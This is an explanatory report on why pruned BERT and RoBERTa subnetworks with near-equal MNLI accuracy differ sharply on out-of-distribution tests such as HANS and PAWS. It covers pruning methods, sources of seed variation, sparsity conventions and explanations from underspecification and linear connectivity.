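# Why pruned language models with equal test accuracy differ out of distribution, and how to report it

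## What is pruned, what is varied and what is tested

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, either single weights or larger units such as attention heads and whole layers. Engineers prune to make a network smaller and faster, and they usually judge the result by its accuracy on ordinary test data. Researchers also prune to find out which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. The remaining parts form a subnetwork of the full model, and one full model contains a great many subnetworks of any given size.

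Test accuracy is a poor guide to how those subnetworks differ. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) pruned one fixed model twelve times, changing only the random seed of the search. The subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is measured on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on examples from a different source, in this case harder examples that researchers built to make a shortcut fail. On one type of these, the subnetworks' accuracy ranged from 4% to 50%. The subnetworks may follow different rules, or the harder test sets may magnify small differences. Deciding which requires details of the pruning, the seeds and the test sets that headline numbers tend to leave out.

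### The networks

Most of the evidence comes from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with smaller checks on RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019. BERT is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small classifier on top and trains the classifier and BERT's own weights together on labelled examples of one task.

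Nearly all of these experiments use BERT-base, which has about 109 million parameters. Roughly 85 million are in the encoder, a stack of 12 Transformer layers. Most of the rest are in the embedding table, which maps each word or word fragment to a vector of 768 numbers.

Every layer contains 12 attention heads, so the model has 144. Heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every position, then adds a weighted mixture of the information there to the vector at the current position. The feed-forward layer that follows (the papers often write "MLP") transforms the vector at each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Heads and feed-forward layers both add their output to a running vector instead of replacing it, so the network still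 runs when one of them is missing.

### Ways of pruning

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, usually the smallest ones. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng et al., 2022) describes the standard routine: train the full model to convergence, set a fraction of the weights to zero, choosing those with the smallest absolute values, retrain the rest, and repeat until enough weights have been removed. The zeros end up scattered across every matrix, and retraining moves the surviving weights away from their values in the full model.

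Structured pruning removes whole attention heads or feed-forward layers. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) scores each part by how much the model's error changes when that part's mask value changes slightly. The procedure removes the 10% of heads and the one feed-forward layer with the lowest scores, and repeats this as long as the network keeps 90% of its original performance.

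A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which parts of the model are removed and which are kept. A model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible masks, which is too many to try, and gradient descent cannot search a list of zeros and ones directly. Learned-mask methods, including Bhaskar and colleagues', therefore let the entries take values between zero and one.

1. Freeze the fine-tuned model, so that no weight changes from here on. Record the average output of every head and feed-forward layer over the training data. When the mask removes a part, that average takes its place.
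2. Give each head and each feed-forward layer one learnable number, which makes 156 numbers for BERT-base. At every training step, combine that number with random noise and squash the result to a value $s$ between 0 and 1. Then stretch and clip it: $z = \min(1, \max(0, 1.2s - 0.1))$. This $z$ is the relaxed mask value. Any $s$ below about 0.08 gives exactly 0 and any $s$ above about 0.92 gives exactly 1, which pushes the entries towards the two ends.
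3. Run the masked network and the full model on the same training examples and compare their predicted label probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that equals zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Gradient descent changes the 156 numbers to reduce it.
4. Add a penalty on the gap $g$ between the current sparsity (the fraction removed) and the target: $\lambda_1 g + \lambda_2 g^2$. Gradient ascent on the two $\lambda$ values adjusts the penalty against any gap that persists. The target itself starts at zero, as the accompanying code, *Heuristic Core*, makes explicit, and climbs slowly. For a final sparsity of 50% the climb takes 9,000 of the 9,300 steps.
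5. Round the relaxed values to 0 or 1 with a threshold. Bhaskar and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that came closest to the target, which was 0.5 for 50% sparsity and 0.35 for 70%.

One search takes about 90 minutes on a single graphics card. It is also sensitive to the learning rate, and a rate off by a factor of three made the training unstable.

The loss in step 3 uses neither the correct labels nor any OOD examples. The search directly constrains only how well the pruned model agrees with the full model on ordinary training sentences, so two masks can score equally well on this measure and still produce different predictions on unusual sentences.

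Liu and colleagues also learn masks, but over single weights. Each weight has a real-valued score, initialised from the weight's magnitude, and the forward pass keeps the weight only if its score exceeds a threshold. The model's weights stay frozen, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' method, but the loss uses the task's labels instead of the full model's predictions. This makes the search much less constrained. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided masks over single weights partly because they can be flexible enough to find a subnetwork that behaves completely differently from the original model. A subnetwork found by switching off only heads and layers is more plausibly something the full model already contained.

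### Which seed changes

Papers on this subject report results "across seeds", and the phrase covers quite different experiments.

The pretraining seed sets BERT's initial weights and the order of the pretraining text. Varying it takes a lot of compute. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-base with different pretraining seeds. Each copy took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They did this because most published findings about BERT were based on a few public copies, which made it hard to separate the properties of the training procedure from the peculiarities of one network.

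Changing the fine-tuning seed takes far less compute than changing the pretraining seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies from the same pretrained weights, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. A linear classifier that maps 768 numbers to three labels has 2,307 parameters, so the 100 networks started out identical in all but about 0.002% of their parameters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that accuracy on OOD tests varies widely with the fine-tuning seed, and that it differs systematically between pretraining seeds on many of them.

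The pruning seed controls the randomness in the search for a mask, while the full model stays fixed. In the learned-mask procedure, it sets the noise in step 2 and, in ordinary training code, also the order of the examples. Varying only this seed best isolates what pruning contributes, because every subnetwork comes from the same weights.

Many pruning studies do not isolate the variation caused by pruning. *When BERT Plays the Lottery* prunes five models fine-tuned with different seeds and finds weak agreement about which heads survive, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.15 and 0.32 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The scoring rule has no random step of its own, so the disagreement presumably comes from fine-tuning. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, prune during fine-tuning and average three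 runs. Rerunning such a pipeline with a new seed changes both the fine-tuning and the pruning, so the resulting spread can't be attributed to pruning alone.

Two further sources of randomness mainly affect large language models. The first is the choice of calibration data, a small text sample. Many pruning methods for these models skip the long training and use this sample to decide what to remove. In *OPTIMA* (2025), the only random step is drawing the sample, which consists of 128 pieces of web text. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) repeats its full pipeline under three seeds on LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The second source is sampling at inference. A model that writes text often picks each next word at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same network can give different answers to the same question. BERT classifiers don't sample, because the evaluation takes the label with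 the highest score.

### The test sets

MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a dataset of sentence pairs, with about 393,000 for training. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, the pair with the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" is labeled "contradiction".

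In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MNLI training set for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The correct label was "entailment" for 2,158 of these pairs and something else for 261. A shortcut that ignores word order and answers "entailment" whenever the words match would therefore be right on 89% of them.

They built HANS to test whether models rely on this heuristic or on two narrower versions of it. One assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, and the other assumes that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. In one HANS pair, the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the words are the same. HANS has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer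 and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. Researchers can score each template separately as a subcase. Bhaskar and colleagues focus on four non-entailment subcases on which the full BERT model does best, including subject–object swaps like the one above and clauses under "if" ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept").

HANS has only two labels, so the evaluation merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment". Half of the 30,000 HANS examples are entailments. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the non-entailment half, while a model that guesses uniformly among the three MNLI labels scores 33% and 67%. Both score 50% on the whole set, so overall accuracy does not distinguish them.

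The overall HANS score also understates differences between models on the non-entailment half. Du and colleagues' full BERT model scores 59.8% on all of HANS. If its accuracy on the entailment half is close to 100%, as is typical, its accuracy on the non-entailment half is about 20%, and a one-point change in the overall score corresponds to a two-point change there. A spread on all of HANS is therefore not comparable with a spread on one subcase.

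The second pair of datasets concerns paraphrases. QQP (Quora Question Pairs) holds about 400,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to say whether the two questions mean the same. Here too, matching words are a strong hint that they do. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only about 20% of the roughly 1,000 QQP pairs with exactly the same words are not paraphrases. The PAWS dataset supplies more of these non-paraphrases. A program swaps words of the same type within a sentence, a language model filters out results that sound unnatural, and five people judge whether the two sentences mean the same. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are labelled "not a paraphrase".

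PAWS scores need a different baseline from HANS scores because PAWS labels are not evenly split. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the pairs built from QQP and 44.2% of those built from Wikipedia, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31% and 44%. After fine-tuning on QQP, Zhang and colleagues' BERT model scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs built from QQP, barely above the 31.3% baseline.

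Later studies use PAWS in different ways. Bhaskar and colleagues keep only the 8,696 QQP-based pairs that are not paraphrases, where always answering "paraphrase" scores 0% and their full model scores 14.8%. Du and colleagues report accuracy on a set of 677 pairs that includes both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, and Liu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall. With 677 pairs, an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the sampling of pairs alone, before any variation between seeds.

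### What "50% sparsity" counts

The three main pruning studies in this report use different denominators to calculate sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues count each attention head and each feed-forward layer as one unit, regardless of size. Their search could remove feed-forward layers but never did, so it pruned only attention heads.

One BERT-base head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, or 196,608 weights in total. Half the heads, 72 of 144, hold 14.2 million. The 12 Transformer layers hold 84.9 million weights in their matrices, two thirds of them in the feed-forward layers, so removing half the heads takes out one sixth of the encoder. (Counting all 156 units strictly, 50% would mean 78 heads and 18% of the encoder. But the figure that Bhaskar and colleagues give for chance overlap between subnetworks matches a count over the 144 heads alone.)

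Liu and colleagues calculate sparsity as a percentage of the weights in the Transformer layers, which they put at 84 million. Du and colleagues calculate it as a percentage of all 109 million parameters, including embeddings, so 20% sparsity leaves 87.2 million in their table. The weight counts below use these definitions.

| Study | Unit of the percentage | Weights removed at 50% | Share of encoder weights |
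|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | heads and feed-forward layers (only heads removed) | 14.2 million | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | weights in the Transformer layers | about 42 million | 50% |
| Du and colleagues | all parameters | about 54.5 million | up to 64%, depending on how many embeddings go |

Similar pruning percentages can refer to very different numbers of removed weights, even within one paper. Du and colleagues also prune 28 of the 144 heads, which they describe as around 20% of the heads. That removes 5.5 million weights, compared with 21.8 million for the 20% row in their table of unstructured pruning. Across papers, a subnetwork at 70% sparsity by Bhaskar and colleagues' count has lost about 23% of its encoder weights, a smaller share than one at 30% sparsity by Liu and colleagues' count.

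The studies are not equivalent even when the amount pruned is converted to weights. Heads are the only parts of BERT that carry information from one word to another, and the model needs this to tell "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". Removing half of the heads may well do more harm on HANS than removing the same number of weights, 14 million, from across the encoder.

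## How far models with equal test accuracy differ

Even unpruned networks with the same accuracy on ordinary test data can behave very differently on out-of-distribution data. The differences among unpruned networks are therefore the baseline for judging any differences that pruning produces.

### A hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which has 9,815 sentence pairs not used in training. The copies also mostly got the same pairs right. All 100 were correct on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

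Two networks that agree on 93.1% of the labels disagree on about 680 pairs, but the best and worst of the 100 scores differ by only about 120 correct answers. Most of the disagreements cancel out in the total, so the networks agree less than their scores suggest.

On HANS, the networks' accuracy on subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. All the networks were tested on the same 1,000 examples, so luck in the choice of examples can't explain the gaps between them. The mean is much closer to the minimum than the maximum, which suggests that many runs scored near zero and a smaller number scored far higher, so "19 ± 17" describes the scores poorly.

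The table gives six of the 15 subcases in which the right answer is "non-entailment". Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that does not follow from it.

| Subcase | Example | Min. (%) | Max. (%) | Mean (%) | Std. dev. (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
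| Clause under "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. / The lawyer saw the banker. | 2 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. / The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

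Twenty of the 30 HANS subcases were stable, with a standard deviation of 2 points or less. In 14 of these, the correct answer is "entailment", which is also the answer the heuristics give, and mean accuracy was 96% or higher. The other six are non-entailment subcases such as passives and disjunctions, where mean accuracy was 6% or lower, so a test on passives alone would have shown little effect of the fine-tuning seed. Only five subcases, all non-entailment, had standard deviations of 12 points or more, and their means were between 19% and 45%.

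MNLI accuracy could hardly have revealed these differences. Only 261 of the roughly 393,000 training pairs have full word overlap and a label other than "entailment". At that rate, the development set would hold six or seven such pairs, and getting all of them wrong would lower a network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

This pattern predates BERT. In a 2018 experiment cited by McCoy and colleagues, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks on an artificial symbol-replacement task. The networks consistently scored above 99% in distribution, but their scores on the most variable OOD set ranged from close to 0% to over 90%.

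### Twelve subnetworks of one BERT

Bhaskar and colleagues used 12 seeds to prune a BERT model that scores 83.3% on MNLI. At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks score within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on clauses under "if" ranges from 4.1% to 50.2%.

They don't fall into a simple order from good to bad, either. Subnetworks 5 and 8 (the numbers only identify the runs) have opposite strengths:

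| Accuracy (%) | Full model | Subnetwork 5 | Subnetwork 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | 86.7 | 19.5 | 41.4 |
| Clause under "if" | 33.0 | 50.2 | 18.0 |

Subnetwork 5 scores 22 points lower than subnetwork 8 on swaps and 32 points higher on "if" clauses. A stronger tendency to predict "non-entailment" can't alone explain this, because it would raise subnetwork 5's score on both subcases. Averaging the two subcases would hide most of the difference, since the averages are 34.9% for subnetwork 5 and 29.7% for subnetwork 8.

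The subnetworks' strengths partly follow the grouping of subcases in HANS. Subnetwork 5 also does comparatively well on clauses under verbs, which are in the same group as "if" clauses. Subnetwork 8 does comparatively well on the preposition subcase, which is in the same group as the swaps. Subnetwork 2 is an exception because it does well on "if" clauses but not on clauses under verbs.

Subnetwork 8 does well on swaps only compared with the other run. It gets 41.4%, less than half of what the full model gets, so pruning greatly reduced accuracy on that subcase in both runs, though by different amounts.

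These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the 100 unpruned networks. The full model scored 86.7% on swaps, while the best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs reached 66%. Bhaskar and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and trained it for five passes through MNLI, while McCoy and colleagues used a lowercase version and three passes. Longer training may account for part of the gap, since Bhaskar and colleagues found that HANS accuracy starts to rise long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

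Ranges are also hard to compare because they grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 3.3 standard deviations for 12 runs and about 5 for 100. The 46-point range on "if" clauses would then correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 14 points, close to the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues measured on the same subcase. This rough estimate is probably too high, because Bhaskar and colleagues chose this subcase as the most extreme. Still, the pruning seed alone seems able to produce about as much variation as the fine-tuning seed does.

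### RoBERTa and the paraphrase task

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, and it does much better on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on RoBERTa with 12 pruning seeds, again at 50% sparsity. MNLI has a "matched" development set, drawn from the same genres of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, drawn from other genres.

| Test | Full model (%) | Subnetworks: min. (%) | Max. (%) | Mean (%) | Std. dev. (points) |
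|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 87.5 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 0.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 87.2 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 0.4 |
| Preposition | 93.2 | 52.2 | 86.4 | 69.1 | 8.9 |
| Subject–object swap | 99.4 | 46.0 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 12.2 |
| Clause under "if" | 83.1 | 45.6 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 11.0 |
| Clause under a verb | 72.6 | 42.3 | 75.6 | 60.4 | 9.6 |

The standard deviations on HANS are 22 to 30 times as large as on matched MNLI. A better full model evidently does not remove this variation. RoBERTa scores 99.4% on swaps before pruning, but its subnetworks still differ by up to 41 points.

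The two MNLI rows are nearly identical. The mismatched examples come from genres absent from RoBERTa's fine-tuning data, yet the spread on them is no wider than on the matched examples. (Bhaskar and colleagues count both sets as in-distribution.) A change of source is evidently not enough to separate the subnetworks, but sentences on which the shortcut fails do separate them.

For the paraphrase task, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP to 30% sparsity, a milder setting than the one for MNLI. This removes about 43 heads, or roughly 10% of the encoder weights. The 12 subnetworks stay within 2 to 3 points of the full model's 91.2% accuracy on QQP, but their accuracy on the non-paraphrases from PAWS varies widely.

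Bhaskar and colleagues plot the PAWS scores without tabulating them and describe the results as similar to those on HANS. The PAWS results are weaker evidence than the RoBERTa table. The full model gets only 14.8% of these PAWS pairs right, so a subnetwork can lose at most 14.8 points.

### Equal to one another, not to the full model

"Equal test accuracy" describes the subnetworks better when they are compared with each other than when they are compared with the full model. RoBERTa's subnetworks lie within 1.7 points of one another on matched MNLI, but even the best is 1.7 points below the full model. Their mean is 2.6 points below it, a gap more than six times their standard deviation. On 9,815 pairs, 2.6 points is about 255 additional errors, a fifth more than the full model makes.

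Two subnetworks differ by 40 points on the HANS swaps with almost no difference in MNLI accuracy. The full model and an average subnetwork differ by 32 points on swaps, but the subnetwork is also measurably worse on MNLI. Some of the 32-point gap may therefore come from general damage caused by pruning, which is roughly constant only when subnetworks are compared with each other.

The subnetworks score similarly on MNLI partly because every search run has the same target sparsity and the same objective, agreement with the full model on MNLI. Scores vary far more among subnetworks that were not optimised this way. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, the scores of random selections of heads and feed-forward layers had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across five seeds before retraining, even on MNLI.

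The same paper suggests that a search has many good masks to choose from because, at any given step, most heads have low importance scores and the procedure could remove any of them with about equal success. A small random influence can then decide which heads it removes. If some of these heads matter for unusual sentences, masks that perform equally well on MNLI will perform differently on HANS.

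Even in distribution, subnetworks may differ noticeably in accuracy on some tasks. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) compares two rules for choosing which BERT heads to remove and reports the spread over five seeds. With half the heads removed, the standard deviation on MNLI is 0.3 to 0.4 points, in line with the RoBERTa table. On QNLI, which involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it is 1.7 points under one rule and 3.5 under the other. Claims that subnetworks have equal accuracy therefore need to be checked on each task.

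Subnetworks with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Two networks that are each right on 85% of the examples can disagree on up to 30% of them, if they never get the same example wrong. McCoy and colleagues measured how often their unpruned networks agreed on individual labels. Bhaskar and colleagues compare their subnetworks by accuracy, so it is unclear how often the subnetworks disagree even on ordinary MNLI sentences.

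### Some subnetworks beat the full model

Subnetwork 5, which has half the full model's attention heads, scores 50.2% on "if" clauses, while the full model scores 33.0% on the same 1,000 examples. With that many examples, the sampling error on each score is about 1.5 points, so picking the best of 12 runs can't explain a gap of 17 points.

RoBERTa is a second, much weaker case. Its best subnetwork gets 75.6% on clauses under verbs, against 72.6% for the full model. Three points is a small margin for the best of 12 subnetworks, and it might well disappear on a new set of sentences. On the other three subcases, no subnetwork reaches the full model's accuracy, and the subnetworks' mean accuracy is below the full model's on all four.

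Pruning usually lowers accuracy on these subcases, but it can also raise it by removing something that interfered. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this more directly by switching off single heads in the full BERT model. Removing one head in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" clauses from 33.0% to 41.1% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.8 points. That head can't explain the gain in subnetwork 5, because subnetwork 5 still contains it. It belongs to the heuristic core, the set of heads found in every subnetwork. Removing a head from outside the core raised accuracy on "if" clauses by only 0.5 points on average, so the 17-point gain must come from a few unusual heads or from the combined effect of removing many.

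Subnetwork 5 falls for the shortcut less often than the full model does, but its 50.2% accuracy is still below the roughly 67% that uniform guessing among the three MNLI labels would score here.

Much larger gains are possible when the search is designed to improve OOD accuracy. Liu and colleagues masked single weights instead of heads and used information from OOD examples in the search. Their subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT, with 20% to 70% of the encoder weights removed, reached nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to the full model on MNLI. They also searched for subnetworks in the pretrained BERT and then fine-tuned those on MNLI. These relied more on the shortcut but still scored nearly 90% on HANS at 50% sparsity.

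These results show that BERT contains subnetworks that barely rely on the shortcut. They don't imply that ordinary pruning will find one, since a search that uses only MNLI doesn't select for low reliance on the shortcut. The comparison with subnetwork 5 is also rough, because masks over single weights are far less constrained than masks over heads.

### Two seeds that nobody has crossed

McCoy and colleagues varied the fine-tuning seed and did not prune, while Bhaskar and colleagues varied the pruning seed but used only one fine-tuned model for each architecture and task. When someone fine-tunes a model and then prunes it, both seeds can affect the result, and neither experiment measures their combined effect.

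A simple model makes the missing piece clear. Let $y_{ij}$ be the accuracy on one subcase after fine-tuning with seed $i$ and pruning with seed $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all seeds, $a_i$ is the shift due to the fine-tuned model, and $b_{ij}$ is the further shift due to the mask. If the shifts are uncorrelated, the total variance is the variance of $a_i$ plus the variance of $b_{ij}$. McCoy and colleagues' runs give the variation between fine-tuned models before pruning, and pruning half the heads may reduce or increase it. Bhaskar and colleagues' runs give the variation of $b_{ij}$ for a single fine-tuned model. The subnetworks of another fine-tuned BERT might barely differ, or differ even more.

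Adding the two published variances would therefore be a mistake, even if the BERT versions and training lengths had matched. The right experiment is to fine-tune several models and prune each with several seeds.

There seems to be no published study of this kind. *When BERT Plays the Lottery* comes closest among the pruning papers. It uses five fine-tuning seeds, but it prunes each model once and evaluates only on standard development sets.

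Sellam and colleagues ran a similar experiment on unpruned models, varying a different pair of seeds. They fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained copies of BERT five times. On the HANS examples where the heuristics fail, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy give the same label about 88% of the time, compared with about 82% for two networks from different copies. This supports McCoy and colleagues' conjecture that redoing the pretraining would make networks more variable. It also shows that measuring the spread with one source of randomness held fixed can understate the total.

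Doing the same for pruning would take a modest amount of compute. In Bhaskar and colleagues' setup, fine-tuning BERT takes about three hours on one graphics card and each pruning run takes about 90 minutes. Ten fine-tuned models with 12 subnetworks each would need around 210 hours, less than a third of the 750 hours they estimate for their own study.

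## The view that the networks follow different rules

When two subnetworks differ by 40 points on the same 1,000 sentences, the natural explanation is that they process those sentences differently. One may use word order while the other uses only word overlap. On this view, the networks also process MNLI sentences differently, but the difference affects too few of them to separate the networks' test accuracies.

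### Many solutions fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives the general argument. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source. Gradient descent changes the weights only to lower the training loss, so if two solutions have the same loss, arbitrary factors such as the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one training reaches. Testing on held-out ID data can't distinguish the two solutions, because they perform equally well on it.

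A simple bound shows how large the hidden difference can be. Suppose networks $f$ and $g$ give different answers on a share $p$ of ID examples. Their ID accuracies can then differ by at most $p$:

$$|A_{\text{ID}}(f) - A_{\text{ID}}(g)| \le p$$

If two rules disagree on a fraction $p$ of a test set, their accuracies on it can differ by at most $p$. For rules that disagree only on non-entailments with full word overlap, $p$ is below 0.1% in MNLI. On a test set made up only of examples where the rules disagree, their accuracies can differ by up to 100 points. The same reasoning applies to pruning masks that agree equally well with the full model on MNLI.

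The paper also fine-tuned 100 BERT models whose MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the best model on MNLI would have been close to choosing one at random for HANS.

That correlation is weaker evidence about the networks themselves, because differences this small on MNLI are partly noise. All 100 models score within one point of each other. If two of them disagree as often as McCoy and colleagues' copies did, the chance selection of sentence pairs in the development set gives the difference between their scores a standard error of up to 0.27 points. Noise in the MNLI ranking would lower its correlation with HANS even if better networks really did better on both.

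### Barriers between fine-tuned copies

Underspecification allows for different rules without showing that training produces them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for signs of them in the weights of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT. They treated each network as a point in a space with one dimension per weight and moved in a straight line from one network to another:

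$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

They measured the loss of the blended network on 512 MNLI pairs at steps of one tenth. The two networks lie in the same basin of the loss surface if the loss stays low throughout, but a barrier separates them if it rises in between. The height of the barrier is the most that the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends.

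Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies that did best and the five that did worst on the non-entailment examples in the lexical-overlap part of HANS. MNLI loss stayed low along paths between two good copies and between two bad ones, but paths from a good copy to a bad one crossed a barrier of high loss.

They then computed a similar measure for every pair of copies, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Grouping the copies by this measure produced two clusters.

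| | Larger cluster (88 copies) | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, mean ± std. dev. (%) | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| HANS lexical overlap, mean ± std. dev. (%) | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |

The grouping used only MNLI loss, yet the clusters differ by 20 points on HANS. This is good evidence that the HANS scores reflect something about the networks and not just a quirk of HANS. Barriers computed on the training loss also predicted HANS accuracy.

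The clusters also follow different shortcuts. Copies that do well on the constituent part of HANS, where the shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any clause inside it, tend to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues infer that networks in the smaller cluster largely ignore sentence structure, while those in the larger one recognise clauses and wrongly treat them as entailed. A network that doesn't recognise a clause has less opportunity to make that mistake. Neither cluster follows the correct rule, and each does better than the other on different examples, so a single scale from worse to better networks can't account for the results.

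Training doesn't bring every network into the same cluster. During fine-tuning on QQP, networks near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but those well inside the smaller one moved further into it.

Juneja and colleagues also report that good and bad copies are connected by curved paths that go around the barrier on the straight line between them. MNLI loss stays almost constant along these paths, but HANS loss rises to a peak, so networks with nearly the same MNLI loss differ greatly on HANS. This fits underspecification very well, but it makes the account of two basins with two rules too simple, because the solutions seem to form a connected family.

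The table supports the same conclusion. The clusters contain 88 and 12 copies, and the gap between their means accounts for only about 30% of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy. The other 70% lies within the clusters, nearly all of it within the larger one, so two rules, one per cluster, would leave most of the variance unexplained.

Another objection is that the smaller cluster simply contains worse networks. Its mean accuracy is lower by 2.5 of the larger cluster's standard deviations on MNLI (half a point) and by 1.9 on HANS. Juneja and colleagues reply that the best of the 12 copies falls 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS and only 1.0 below it on MNLI, but that difference is small. Their better argument is that accuracy on the constituent examples falls as MNLI accuracy rises, whereas a general difference in quality would make the two rise together.

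Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. On QQP the clusters differ by 0.7 points of F1, and on PAWS by 1.2 (43.6 against 42.4). Juneja and colleagues concede that reliance on matching words may not describe the difference there correctly. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa have barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Pruning a single RoBERTa model still gives subnetworks that differ by up to 41 points on HANS, so a wide spread doesn't require separate basins.

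Some of the divergence apparently starts in the classifier. When Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier with BERT frozen before fine-tuning everything, the barriers shrank and most of the clustering disappeared. This cannot directly explain Bhaskar and colleagues' results, because their subnetworks all inherit the same frozen weights from one model. Those results must come from differences in which heads each mask keeps.

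### Competing subnetworks

One candidate explanation comes from research on grokking, in which a small network memorizes the answers to a toy problem, such as an arithmetic exercise, and much later suddenly starts to solve new examples. Merrill and colleagues explained this in 2023 as a competition between two subnetworks. A dense one that memorizes dominates at first, and then a sparse one that generalizes takes over.

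BERT's training looks similar, because HANS accuracy starts to rise long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore asked whether a fine-tuned BERT also contains rival subnetworks, each with its own solution. Pruning with different seeds might then uncover different rivals. They derived two predictions from this competing-subnetworks hypothesis:

1. The model should split into disjoint subnetworks, which use different heads.
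2. The model's effective size should fall when it begins to generalize.

Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's on a chosen dataset. To estimate it, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning to sparsities of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. They averaged accuracy over three seeds and took the highest sparsity that met the 3-point limit.

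The prediction of disjoint subnetworks failed. Nine heads appear in all 24 of the MNLI subnetworks, 12 pruned to 50% sparsity and 12 pruned to 70%. If the 12 sparser ones had each kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all of them would be

$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008$$

However, random choice is a weak baseline. Every search has the same objective, so some heads would recur under almost any theory. The subnetworks are also too large for all of them to be disjoint. If each keeps half the heads, two can be disjoint only if they are exact complements, and a third must overlap with at least one of them.

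It is more telling that the same nine heads appear both in the subnetworks at 70% sparsity, which follow the shortcut almost completely, and in those at 50%, many of which follow it only partly. The other heads show a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often a head survives at 50% and how often it survives at 70%. The partly generalizing subnetworks therefore look like the shortcut-following ones with more heads added, rather than alternatives to them.

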